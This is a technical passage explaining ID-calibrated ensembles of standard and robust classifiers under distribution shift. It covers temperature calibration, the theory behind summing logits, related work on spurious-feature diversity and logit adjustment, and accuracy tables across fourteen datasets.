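Calibration removes the difference. If T is the right temperature for the original model, 3T is right for the tripled one, because dividing the tripled logits by 3T gives the same result as dividing the original logits by T. The calibrated probabilities are therefore identical, and the ensemble predicts B in both cases.

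Without calibration, multiplying the standard model's logits by a large enough factor makes the robust model irrelevant. The standard model's probability for its top class approaches 1, so the average for that class is at least about 0.5. No other class can reach 0.5 unless the robust model gives it a probability of 1. The ensemble therefore makes the same predictions as the standard model, including its errors on OOD data. Kumar and colleagues make this argument for ensembles that add logits, and it also holds for ensembles that average probabilities.

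After calibration, the models can still differ in confidence on a single input. In the example, the ensemble makes the robust model's prediction because that model's confidence is 0.9 and the standard model's is 0.8. Under the assumptions in the mathematical analysis, adding the two calibrated models' logits is the best way to combine them on ID data.

### Matching confidence instead of minimising log loss

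The usual way to fit a temperature is to minimise log loss, the average of −log(the probability given to the true label). Kumar and colleagues instead used the matching rule from Luo and colleagues, who designed it so that several hospitals could recalibrate a shared classifier without revealing patients' records. Each hospital needs to report only the classifier's accuracy and mean confidence, with some random noise added.

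Matching mean confidence to accuracy is a weaker condition than calibration. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on half its inputs, where it is right 70% of the time, and 0.6 on the other half, where it is right 80% of the time. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, but its ECE is 0.20.

The two rules can also choose very different temperatures. In the four-example search above, the matching rule uses only the number of errors, so it gives T ≈ 2.14 whichever example the model got wrong. Log loss gives T ≈ 1.2 if the error is on the example with a gap of 1, and T ≈ 7.4 if it is on the example with a gap of 4. To see why, write gᵢ for the gap, pᵢ for the confidence after scaling, and cᵢ for 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. With two classes, the rules require

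matching: Σᵢ (cᵢ − pᵢ) = 0,

log loss: Σᵢ gᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

Log loss weights each example by its gap, so a single confident error can raise the temperature a lot. The effect is exaggerated here because there are only four examples, and one error among 500 would have much less influence.

Kumar and colleagues chose the matching rule because it had worked better than log loss in experiments by Luo and colleagues. Those experiments used images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at the highest severity. Matching gave a lower ECE for 14 of the 15 corruptions on CIFAR-10, all 15 on CIFAR-100 (a similar data set with 100 classes) and 9 on ImageNet, with one tie.

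But Luo and colleagues fitted each temperature on images with the same corruption as the test images, while an ID-calibrated ensemble has only ID data. Their results on unmodified images are the closer comparison:

| ECE on unmodified images | No calibration | Log loss | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.9% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

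Matching is clearly better only on CIFAR-100, so there is little evidence for preferring it on ID data. Both rules do better than no calibration on all three data sets.

### The validation data

Kumar and colleagues use only ID validation data to choose the temperatures and every other setting. If they had tuned the temperatures on data from the shift they then tested, their OOD results would not apply to a developer without OOD data.

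The calibration set has only 500 examples, so at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are missing from it. The method can still work because it estimates only one number per model, from the confidence and accuracy over all classes together. Methods with more parameters need far more data. When Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling, one of the more flexible linear methods, on a CIFAR-100 network, it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. On ImageNet, the matrix fit did not converge.

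The accuracy used as the target in the temperature search is an estimate. With 500 examples, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time, and about 2 points for one that is right 70% of the time. A temperature fitted on so few examples can therefore leave mean confidence a point or two away from true accuracy.

### The five kinds of robust model

Kumar and colleagues took trained models from earlier studies, so the robust models come from several unrelated techniques.

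| Robust model | Standard model | Test shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No metadata as input, extra pretraining | Metadata as input | LandCover and Cropland (satellite data), CelebA (portraits) |
| Last layer trained | All layers fine-tuned | Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet, CIFAR-10 to STL |
| Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Ordinary training | Waterbirds, MNLI (pairs of sentences), CivilComments (online comments) |
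| CORAL | Ordinary training | iWildCam |

**Training without metadata.** Some inputs come with metadata, such as climate data for a satellite recording or tags for makeup and beards on a portrait. Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found in *In-N-Out* that a model given this metadata as an extra input is often more accurate ID but can be less accurate OOD, because the relation between metadata and label may change. Their robust model first learns to predict the metadata from the image or recording, then uses the resulting features to learn the label. It does not receive the metadata at prediction time.

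This pretraining uses unlabelled inputs from both distributions, and Xie and colleagues found the OOD inputs crucial for the gain in OOD accuracy. On these three data sets, the robust model has therefore already learned from unlabelled OOD inputs, and the ban on OOD data applies only to calibrating and combining the models. *In-N-Out* also refers to a longer procedure that adds self-training, in which one model learns from labels predicted by another, but Kumar and colleagues use the model from before that step.

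**Last-layer training.** The standard model is fully fine-tuned, while the robust model has only its last layer trained. Both come from Kumar and colleagues' study of feature distortion. They start from a version of CLIP for DomainNet and from a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images for the other three shifts.

CLIP can classify images by zero-shot prompting. It turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, compares an image with phrases such as "photo of an apple" and "photo of a banana", and picks the closest phrase. The comparison scores serve as logits, so temperature scaling works as it does for any other classifier. The robust model needs no labelled ImageNet examples for training, but it still needs the 500 labelled examples for calibration.

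**Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)** minimises the average loss on the predefined group where that loss is highest, instead of the average over all examples as in ordinary training. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and waterbirds on land are rare in training. A model can do badly on a rare group with little effect on its overall average loss, but group DRO focuses training on that group when its loss is the highest.

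*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found that this fails when a network is large enough to fit all its training data. The training loss is then near zero in every group, but the network can still do badly on new examples from some groups. Stopping training early or penalising large weights more strongly raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. The original method requires a group label for each training example, so the developer has to know the spurious feature in advance.

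**CORAL.** The name is short for correlation alignment. Sun and Saenko's *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds a penalty to the training loss when a network's features vary together differently in two domains, such as two sets of images from different sources. *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) gives the penalty for one layer as

loss = classification loss + λ ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

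where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the layer's d features in the two domains, the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues describe a version that also penalises differences in the features' means. The original method compares labelled images from one domain with unlabelled images from the target domain. The iWildCam training pictures come from more than 200 cameras, so there the penalty can compare cameras within the ID data and needs no OOD pictures.

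### Costs

The main drawback is having to run two models, which takes twice the compute of one if they are the same size. The developer also has to store both sets of parameters. Running the models in parallel avoids most of the added delay but takes more hardware. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single model to reproduce the ensemble's outputs, which would remove the need to run and store two models, but they leave this to future work.

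The amount of extra training needed to obtain the second model depends on the technique. Zero-shot CLIP needs none, and training one layer on frozen features takes little compute. Group DRO and CORAL require a second full training run, and group DRO may also require group labels.

Calibration adds little computation. The networks process each validation example once, and every step of the search only rescales the stored logits. Guo and colleagues report that fitting a temperature by log loss takes a fraction of a second, and a binary search on 500 examples is similarly quick. They also note that the validation set can be the one already used to choose hyperparameters, in which case calibration needs no new labels.

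The two models only have to produce scores for the same list of classes. They can have different architectures, which weight averaging does not allow, and even different inputs, such as when only one model receives metadata.

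## Mathematical analysis: when combining calibrated models should work

Two models are worth combining if each contributes evidence about the label that the other lacks and the combination weights that evidence correctly. Kumar and colleagues formalise this in a simplified setting. They prove that adding the logits of two calibrated models is the best way to combine them on ID data if the models' outputs are independent given the label. They then analyse how this sum performs under three idealised distribution shifts.

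### The best combination on ID data

Write s for the standard model's logits on an input and r for the robust model's. The proof makes three assumptions about ID data:

1. Both models are jointly calibrated, so P(y | s) = softmax(s)_y and P(y | r) = softmax(r)_y for every class y.
2. The outputs are independent given the label. Among photographs of foxes, for example, the robust model's output gives no help in predicting the standard model's.
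3. The classes are balanced, so each of the K classes has probability 1/K.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class when both outputs are known:

P(y | r, s) = P(r, s | y) P(y) / P(r, s).

By independence, P(r, s | y) = P(r | y) P(s | y). Bayes' rule also gives P(r | y) = P(y | r) P(r) / P(y), and the same for s. Substituting these,

P(y | r, s) = [P(y | r) P(y | s) / P(y)] × [P(r) P(s) / P(r, s)].

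The second bracket is the same for every class, and so is P(y) when the classes are balanced. The probability of a class is therefore proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities for it. Those are proportional to exp(r_y) and exp(s_y), so

P(y | r, s) = softmax(r + s)_y.

The class with the highest summed logit is thus the most probable label given both outputs. Choosing the most probable label for each pair of outputs minimizes errors, so no other function of the two outputs can have a lower ID error (Proposition 4.1 in the paper). Each model's own prediction is also a function of the two outputs, so the ensemble is at least as accurate ID as either model.

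With two classes, A and B, the calculation is easier in odds. The odds for A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and adding logits multiplies the odds. In the earlier example, the standard model gives A a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4, and the robust model gives it 0.1, or odds of 1/9. The product is 4/9, so the ensemble predicts B, with a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69.

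Counting cases gives the same answer. Take 1,000 inputs of class A and 1,000 of class B. Suppose the standard model produces this output on 400 As and 100 Bs, a ratio of 4, and the robust model produces its output on 50 As and 450 Bs, a ratio of 1/9. By independence, the robust model's output occurs on 5% of the 400 As and 45% of the 100 Bs, so the two outputs occur together on 20 As and 45 Bs, a ratio of 4/9.

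The ensemble is strictly better than both models if the two sometimes disagree and neither is always more confident when they do. If the robust model were more confident in every disagreement between two classes, the ensemble would always make the robust model's prediction and gain nothing.

### Three idealised shifts

The proof requires the models to be calibrated on the distribution where they are used, but an ID-calibrated ensemble calibrates them only on ID data. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe how the meaning of each model's output might change under a shift. They still assume independence and balanced classes.

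**The spurious signal is missing.** In the BREEDS example, a model might learn to recognise bears by the sloth bear's shaggy mane, which the brown and polar bears in the OOD photographs lack. In the idealised version, the standard model's logits are then all zero, so it gives every class the same probability. The robust model's logits still rank the classes correctly, though their scale may be wrong. Adding zeros to the robust model's logits leaves them unchanged, so the ensemble makes the same predictions as the robust model and is at least as accurate as the standard model.

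**Both signals are weaker.** Features that identify land use in one country may be less common in another. The two models still produce logits s and r, but the true probabilities are now softmax(τs) and softmax(τr), where τ is the same positive number for both. If τ is 1/2, the true odds are the square roots of the models' odds. The scaled logits τs and τr are calibrated on the new distribution, so by Proposition 4.1 the best combination is τs + τr, or τ(s + r). This ranks the classes in the same order as s + r, so the ensemble still predicts the best label, although it is too confident.

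If the OOD data are a mixture of these two cases, the ensemble's error is the weighted average of its errors in each, and the same is true of the individual models. The ensemble is therefore at least as accurate as both individual models on the mixture too (Proposition 4.2).

**The spurious signal is reversed.** In the Waterbirds OOD data, the background suggests the wrong bird. The idealised version assumes that the true probabilities are softmax(−βs) given the standard model's output s, and softmax(αr) given the robust model's output r, with α and β positive. By the earlier derivation, the best combination is αr − βs. It subtracts s because the standard model's output is evidence against its own prediction, whereas the ensemble adds s.

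Proposition 4.3 states that the ensemble's accuracy then lies between the two models'. When the ensemble and the robust model predict different classes, the ensemble's class has the lower robust logit, so it must have the higher standard logit. Under this shift, both differences make the ensemble's class less likely to be correct, so disagreeing with the robust model never helps. When the ensemble disagrees with the standard model, its class has the lower standard logit and the higher robust logit, and both differences make it more likely to be correct.

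The following table gives the odds for A in each case, with τ = 1/2 for the weaker signals and α = β = 1 elsewhere.

| Case | Standard model | Robust model | Ensemble | True odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 4 | 1/9 | 4/9, predicts B | 4/9, B more likely |
| Spurious signal missing | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9, predicts B | 1/9, B more likely |
| Both signals weaker | 4 | 1/9 | 4/9, predicts B | 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, B more likely |
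| Spurious signal reversed | 4 | 1/3 | 4/3, predicts A | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, B more likely |

In the last row, the robust model alone would predict B and be right 12 times out of 13. The ensemble predicts A because the standard model is more confident. The ensemble would have predicted B even under the reversal if the robust model had kept its earlier odds of 1/9, so a reversed signal causes errors on inputs where the robust model is unsure.

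### What the shifts do to accuracy

A hypothetical pair of models shows how these odds translate into accuracies. There are two equally common classes. The standard model always has a confidence of 0.8. The robust model has a confidence of 0.99 on a random half of the inputs and 0.55 on the other half. Both are calibrated ID, and their outputs are independent given the label. When they disagree, the ensemble follows the more confident one, so it uses the robust model's prediction on the half where that model's confidence is 0.99 and the standard model's on the other half.

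| Data | Standard model | Robust model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 80.0% | 77.0% | 89.5% |
| Spurious signal missing, standard model gives equal probabilities | 50.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Both signals weaker (τ = 1/2) | 66.7% | 71.7% | 78.8% |
| Spurious signal reversed | 20.0% | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| Spurious signal missing, standard model still has confidence 0.8 | 50.0% | 77.0% | 74.5% |

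The propositions don't cover the last row, where the standard model's predictions are no better than guesses but its confidence hasn't dropped. The ensemble is then less accurate than the robust model. The favourable result for a missing signal therefore depends on the standard model's confidence dropping when the signal disappears. Kumar and colleagues found that a standard model calibrated on ID data can be both more confident and less accurate than the robust model OOD.

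Equal weakening is a stronger condition than the ensemble needs. Suppose the robust model keeps its accuracy, while the standard model keeps its confidence of 0.8 but its OOD accuracy falls to q. The ensemble's accuracy is then half of 99% plus half of q, which exceeds the robust model's 77% whenever q is above 55%. That threshold is the robust model's accuracy on the inputs where the ensemble uses the standard model's prediction instead. In this example, the standard model's accuracy can fall from 80% to 56% and the ensemble will still beat the robust model.

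### Adding logits and averaging probabilities

The proofs are about adding logits, while the method averages probabilities. With two classes, the two rules always predict the same label. If the models give A probabilities p and q, the average favours A when p + q > 1, or p > 1 − q. This is the same condition as

[p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)] > 1,

which says that the product of the odds favours A. All three propositions therefore apply to averaged probabilities in tasks with two classes, such as telling cropland from other land.

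With three or more classes, the ID result no longer extends to averaging probabilities. In the earlier example with a fox, a coyote and a bobcat, averaging the probabilities predicted fox, while summing the logits predicted coyote. If those two models were calibrated and independent given the label, and the species were equally common, coyote would be right 64% of the time and fox 25%. The proof for equally weakened signals also needs logits, because rescaling the logits can change which class has the highest average probability.

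The other results still hold when the ensemble averages probabilities instead of logits. When the spurious signal is missing, averaging the robust model's probabilities with equal ones doesn't change its ranking of the classes, so the ensemble still matches the robust model. The argument for a reversed signal also still works, because it depends only on which of two classes each model ranks higher.

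In theory, then, adding logits should work better on ID data, but Kumar and colleagues found that averaging probabilities was slightly more reliable OOD. One likely reason is that an overconfident model can give the right class a probability near zero without good evidence. This is enough to rule the class out when logits are added, while averaging limits the harm.

### Are the outputs independent?

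Kumar and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the outputs of the standard and robust models are independent given the label. They make this assumption because standard training often produces models that rely only on simple spurious patterns, while robust training steers models away from those patterns. They also note that their assumption is weaker than those in earlier theories, which put the robust and spurious features in separate parts of the input.

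But a standard model may well use the robust features too. In the earlier cow and camel example, the model with higher ID accuracy used both the animal's shape and the background. Suppose on one photograph the shape gives odds of 3 for cow and the background gives odds of 1/4. A standard model that combines them correctly has odds of 3/4 and predicts camel. A robust model that uses only the shape has odds of 3. The ensemble counts the shape twice, so its odds are 9/4 and it predicts cow.

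Since 3/4 already reflects all the evidence, the ensemble is less accurate than the standard model on photographs like this one. Both models are calibrated, and independence is the only assumption that fails. Under distribution shift, the same double counting can help because it gives more weight to the feature that stays reliable.

Some overlap of this kind seems likely in practice, because several of the pairs that Kumar and colleagues tested start from the same pretrained network. For example, they paired a fully fine-tuned network with one that had only its last layer trained.

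Some other kinds of dependence do no harm. For example, blur makes both models less confident on the same photographs, so their outputs are related even among photographs of one species. But if, within both the blurred and the sharp photographs, the models are calibrated and independent given the label and the classes are balanced, the derivation gives the same rule for each group. Adding the logits is therefore still best overall.

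### Unequal class frequencies

If some classes are more common than others, P(y) no longer drops out of the derivation. Kumar and colleagues show that the best combination becomes

P(y | r, s) = softmax(r + s − m)_y, where m_y = log P(y).

A calibrated model's probabilities already reflect how common each class is, so adding two models' logits counts those frequencies twice. Subtracting m removes the extra count.

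This correction can reverse a prediction on which both models agree. Suppose 90% of a camera's pictures show foxes and 10% show bobcats, so the odds for fox are 9 before seeing a picture. On one picture, each model gives odds of 2 for fox. Both predict fox, but odds of 2 are well below 9, so both outputs are evidence for bobcat. The product of their odds is 4, and dividing by 9 gives 4/9, so the picture is more likely to show a bobcat. The published procedure for ID-calibrated ensembles has no such correction, and averaging the two probabilities would give fox.

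With the correction, the ID result holds for any class frequencies. The OOD results also require the class frequencies to be the same OOD as ID. Kumar and colleagues warn that the ensemble can do worse than the robust model if these frequencies change substantially.

A related problem arises when the robust model is a zero-shot model. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, where some subjects are far more common than others, and its outputs favour the common ones. Subtracting the log frequencies would correct this, but developers who use CLIP usually can't inspect its training data. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, estimate the hidden frequencies from the model's behaviour. For a test set with balanced classes, their combined model is

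f_gla(x) = f_ft(x) + f_zs(x) − π_s − π_p,

where f_ft is the fine-tuned model, f_zs is the zero-shot model, π_s holds the log class frequencies in the fine-tuning data, and π_p holds the estimated ones in the pretraining data. If the test classes have known, unequal frequencies, one adds their logs. The proof follows the same steps as Proposition 4.1 and also assumes independence given the label. It further assumes that only the class frequencies change between data sets, while the inputs within each class stay the same.

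Zhu and colleagues estimate π_p in two ways. The first searches for the frequencies q that minimize the errors of the corrected zero-shot model, f_zs − log q, on labelled data. The second uses the fact that a calibrated model's average probability for a class equals that class's frequency in the data it is calibrated on. Suppose a zero-shot model gives "dog" an average probability of 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.3 on pictures of cats. If a share q of the pretraining pictures were dogs and the rest were cats, the average over the pretraining data would be 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q). Setting this equal to q gives q = 0.75. Averaging the predictions over a balanced data set would give 0.60, which understates the imbalance.

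With many classes, the same condition becomes a system of equations that a short iteration solves. With 16 labelled pictures per class, this correction alone raised the zero-shot model's average accuracy on eleven data sets from 59.1% to 62.0%. The search for the fewest errors raised it to 60.7%.

To test the full method, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and sorted the classes by estimated frequency in the pretraining data. They compared their ensemble with WiSE-FT, a weight-space ensemble of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models.

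| ImageNet accuracy | All classes | Most common third of classes | Middle third | Rarest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 78.0% | 69.8% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 77.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% |
| Generalized Logit Adjustment | 82.8% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.8% |

Both ensembles are more accurate than the fine-tuned model on the common classes. On the rarest third, WiSE-FT falls 0.9 points below the fine-tuned model, and Generalized Logit Adjustment is 1.5 points above it. The correction may not explain the whole gap between the two methods, because WiSE-FT averages the models' weights and Generalized Logit Adjustment adds their outputs. A plain sum of the two models' logits is a closer comparison, and the corrected sum beat it on all eleven data sets with 16 images per class. When Zhu and colleagues varied the mixing coefficient on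 ImageNet, the corrected ensemble did best when it mixed the two models equally, as the theory predicts.

After training on 16 images per ImageNet class, they also tested the method on four test sets with distribution shift, where it was 0.3 to 3.4 points more accurate than the zero-shot model. CoOp, which learns the text prompts instead of changing the network, was less accurate than the zero-shot model on three of the four.

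The correction may not transfer to a new kind of image. Using eight animal classes, Zhu and colleagues applied an estimate of the overall pretraining bias to sketches, and accuracy dropped from 92.25% to 89.50%. An estimate made from sketches raised it to 93.00%. The experiment was small, with 50 sketches per class, so the loss amounts to eleven pictures and the gain to three. But it illustrates a problem that class corrections share with temperatures. A value fitted on ID data may be wrong OOD, and fitting it on OOD data requires labels that the developer doesn't have.

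### Different spurious features, different errors

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain the benefit of ensembles differently. In their theory, ensembling helps even when both models rely on spurious features, as long as they rely on different ones, because they then make different errors.

Their example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur. The test picture shows a brown dog on grass. For dog, cow and camel, the models' scores are

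(0.4, 0.6, 0) from the model that uses the background,

(0.4, 0, 0.6) from the model that uses the fur,

(0.4, 0.3, 0.3) on average.

The average of the two models is correct even though each model alone is wrong. The shape contributes 0.4 to the correct class in both models, while averaging halves the spurious scores because they go to different classes.

Lin and colleagues measure the size of a shift by a number p between 0 and 1. In the ID data, every spurious feature indicates the right class. In the OOD data, each spurious feature independently still indicates the right class with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it indicates one of the three classes at random, so it indicates each wrong class with probability p/3. Invariant features, such as shape, always indicate the right class. A model adds up one vote for each feature it has learned.

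Suppose each model has learned two invariant and three spurious features, and the models share no features. A single model is wrong if all three of its spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. If two of them indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the first wrong class ties with the correct class at two features each. This has probability 6(p/3)³, and random noise breaks the tie, so the model is wrong in half of these cases. Its total error is 5p³/27, or 13.5% at p = 0.9.

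The ensemble has four invariant and six spurious votes, so a wrong class needs at least four of the six spurious votes to tie. The ensemble's error is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729, or 2.7% at p = 0.9. In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, the single models reached 86.6% accuracy and the ensemble 97.4%, in line with these counts. Their paper gives the single model's error as p³/9, which would mean 91.9% accuracy and doesn't fit their simulation. The dog on grass is one of the cases the ensemble corrects. Two votes for dog and three for cow, divided by five, give the scores 0.4 and 0.6.

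For a model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, OOD accuracy rises with

t = ((1 − p) n_s + n_v) / √n_s.

Combining two such models with no features in common multiplies t by √2, because the average lead of the correct class doubles while the random part of the vote grows only by a factor of √2. If the models share all their spurious features, t stays the same and the ensemble gains nothing. Adding a weak model can reduce t. For example, at p = 0.9, a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features has t ≈ 1.57, but combining it with a model that has 20 different spurious features and no invariant features lowers t to about 1.42.

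Lin and colleagues tested the idea on MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, each with 32 coloured patches. In training, the digit determines the colour of every patch. At test time, each patch takes a random colour with probability p. The researchers trained two small networks that differed only in their random starting weights and added their outputs. As a control, they used SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches have the same colour and so form a single spurious feature. The accuracies below are averages over 20 repetitions.

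| p | 32 features, each network | 32 features, ensemble | One feature, each network | One feature, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.8%, 96.1% | 98.1% | 54.9%, 55.0% | 54.9% |
| 0.7 | 71.1%, 71.8% | 78.6% | 37.4%, 37.6% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 48.6%, 49.3% | 55.3% | 27.9%, 28.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.9 | 26.0%, 26.6% | 29.3% | 19.3%, 19.5% | 19.3% |

The ensemble helps only when there are several spurious features. Blacking out one patch at a time showed that the two networks relied on different patches. In a separate run at p = 0.8, accuracy rose from 49.3% with one network to 56.0% with two and 64.9% with sixteen. With a single spurious feature, the networks cannot rely on different ones. A classifier that used only the colour would be right 37% of the time at p = 0.7, almost exactly the networks' accuracy.

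The experiment supports the mechanism, but the data were built to match the theory, and both networks are standard models. Lin and colleagues examined WiSE-FT on real images, using ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. The averaged model was right when both original models were wrong much more often than it was wrong when both were right, especially OOD. The latter happened on about 0.5% of the inputs in each data set. On some of the shifted sets, the averaged model lost accuracy on inputs where exactly one of the original models was right. Lin and colleagues attribute this loss to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which their method, balanced averaging, is designed to reduce. WiSE-FT averages weights, so these counts are only indirect evidence about ensembles that average probabilities.

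### How the two theories fit together

In both theories, the ensemble gains accuracy because its members' errors differ, and it loses that gain if one member is much more confident than its accuracy justifies. If two models in the voting example have no features in common, their outputs also satisfy Kumar and colleagues' assumption of independence given the label.

The theories differ on what the second model has to provide. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, it provides features that stay predictive under the shift, and when the spurious signal is missing, the ensemble can at best match the robust model. In Lin and colleagues' theory, two standard models can be enough, and learning more kinds of spurious features can itself improve OOD accuracy. Their theory shows that adding outputs usually beats the individual models, but not that it is the best possible combination.

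The two analyses also reach different conclusions about reversed signals because Lin and colleagues average accuracy over many possible shifts, whereas Proposition 4.3 concerns one shift in which the standard model's whole output is misleading. Across the shifts Lin and colleagues consider, a spurious feature is as likely to indicate one wrong class as another, so the errors tend to cancel. If every spurious feature reverses at once, the errors all point the same way and diversity doesn't help.

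An ensemble of two models can correct an error that both make only if there are more than two classes. With two classes, if both models give the wrong class a probability above one half, so does their average, and any gain must come from inputs on which exactly one model is right. Correcting shared errors may therefore explain part of the gain on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but it can't explain a gain on a two-class task such as recognising cropland.

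## The fourteen-dataset comparison

The mathematical analysis predicts that an ID-calibrated ensemble will be at least as accurate as both of its members when a spurious signal disappears or all signals weaken equally, and that its accuracy will fall between theirs when the spurious signal reverses. Kumar and colleagues compared the standard model, the robust model and the ensemble on eleven natural shifts and three constructed ones, using trained models published in earlier studies.

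The fourteen datasets are pairs of ID and OOD data. Three of the natural shifts share ImageNet as their ID data, so there are only twelve ID test sets, nine of them for natural shifts. The preprint's abstract mentions eleven natural shifts, while Kumar and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings mentions ten. The supplement to the proceedings version still has results for eleven.

### The data sets

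The natural shifts are changes of place, of subtypes within a class, or of visual style. In LandCover, the shift is a change of place, from ID locations outside Africa to OOD locations in Africa. The task is to classify each location as one of six land types, such as grassland or savanna, from a series of measurements by NASA's MODIS satellite. Only the standard model receives the metadata, which are climate data such as the location's temperature.

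CelebA consists of portraits labelled "male" or "female", each with seven metadata tags. The people in the OOD portraits all wear hats, while those in the ID portraits don't. Kumar and colleagues count the hats as a change of style, and suggest that a hat may hide or weaken some of the facial features that a model uses.

MNLI is one of the constructed shifts. Each input is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the ID data, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" tend to appear in contradictions, and in the OOD data this correlation is reversed. For example, "The museum is open every day" implies "The museum never closes on Sundays", but a model that relies on the word "never" would label the pair a contradiction.

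The other eleven shifts are as follows.

| Shift | Task | ID data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | Cropland or other land, from a satellite image | Iowa, Missouri, Illinois | Indiana, Kentucky |
| iWildCam | Animal species in a camera-trap picture | More than 200 cameras | Cameras in other places |
| Living-17 | 17 kinds of animal | Some species of each kind | Other species |
| Entity-30 | 30 categories, such as food or insect | Some subtypes of each category | Other subtypes |
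| DomainNet | Object shown | Sketches | Photographs |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | Object or animal shown | CIFAR-10 | STL, without its monkeys, which CIFAR-10 lacks |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 classes | ImageNet | A later re-collection |
| ImageNet-R | As above | ImageNet | Art and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | As above | ImageNet | Sketches |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Backgrounds mostly match the bird | Backgrounds reversed |
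| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless comment | Mentions of a Christian identity go with harmless comments | The same mentions go with toxic comments |

### Results on the natural shifts

The next table shows accuracies in per cent. The standard model's figure on STL comes from Kumar and colleagues' study of feature distortion, which is also the source of the models for that shift. The two OOD figures marked ≈ are estimates based on the published averages.

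| Shift | ID, standard | ID, robust | ID, ensemble | OOD, standard | OOD, robust | OOD, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandCover | 76.9 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Cropland | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| iWildCam | 82.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 61.1 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| Living-17 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
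| DomainNet | 83.9 | 89.2 | 91.2 | ≈55 | ≈87 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 90.4 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 97.4 | 92.0 | 97.2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 71.5 | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 52.4 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 40.5 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| Average, counting ImageNet once for ID | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |

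On average, the ensemble is 1.6 points more accurate than the standard model ID and 2.2 points more accurate than the robust model OOD. It matches or beats the better of its two members on eight of the nine ID test sets and ten of the eleven OOD ones. The exceptions are CIFAR-10, where it is 0.2 points behind the standard model ID, and DomainNet, where it is about a point behind the robust model OOD. So on nine of the eleven shifts, it meets the strict criterion of being at least as accurate as the better model both ID and OOD.

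Many of these wins are small. Kumar and colleagues report the spread between training runs for seven of the eleven shifts. They don't define this figure, though one caption refers to confidence intervals. On LandCover, for example, the ensemble's OOD accuracy is 60.8% with a spread of 0.8, and the robust model's is 60.4% with a spread of 1.1. STL is the only one of the seven where the ensemble's OOD lead over the robust model is well outside the spread (2.2 points, with a spread of 0.2 for each model). The ensemble's largest leads over the better single model are 4.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.3 points on iWildCam, but they report no spread for either.

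The direction of the differences is more convincing than their size. The ensemble is more accurate OOD than the robust model in seven of eight cases, counting the three ImageNet shifts as one case because they use the same two models, and leaving out the tie on Living-17. If each case were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a result at least this good would be 9/256, or about 3.5%.

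The tie on Living-17 is what the theory predicts for a missing spurious signal, an idealised case that Living-17 itself motivated. But the theory assumes that the standard model's outputs become uninformative in that case, and the model's accuracy of 77.7% on 17 classes shows that they don't. The tie is therefore weak evidence for that explanation.

### Results on the constructed shifts

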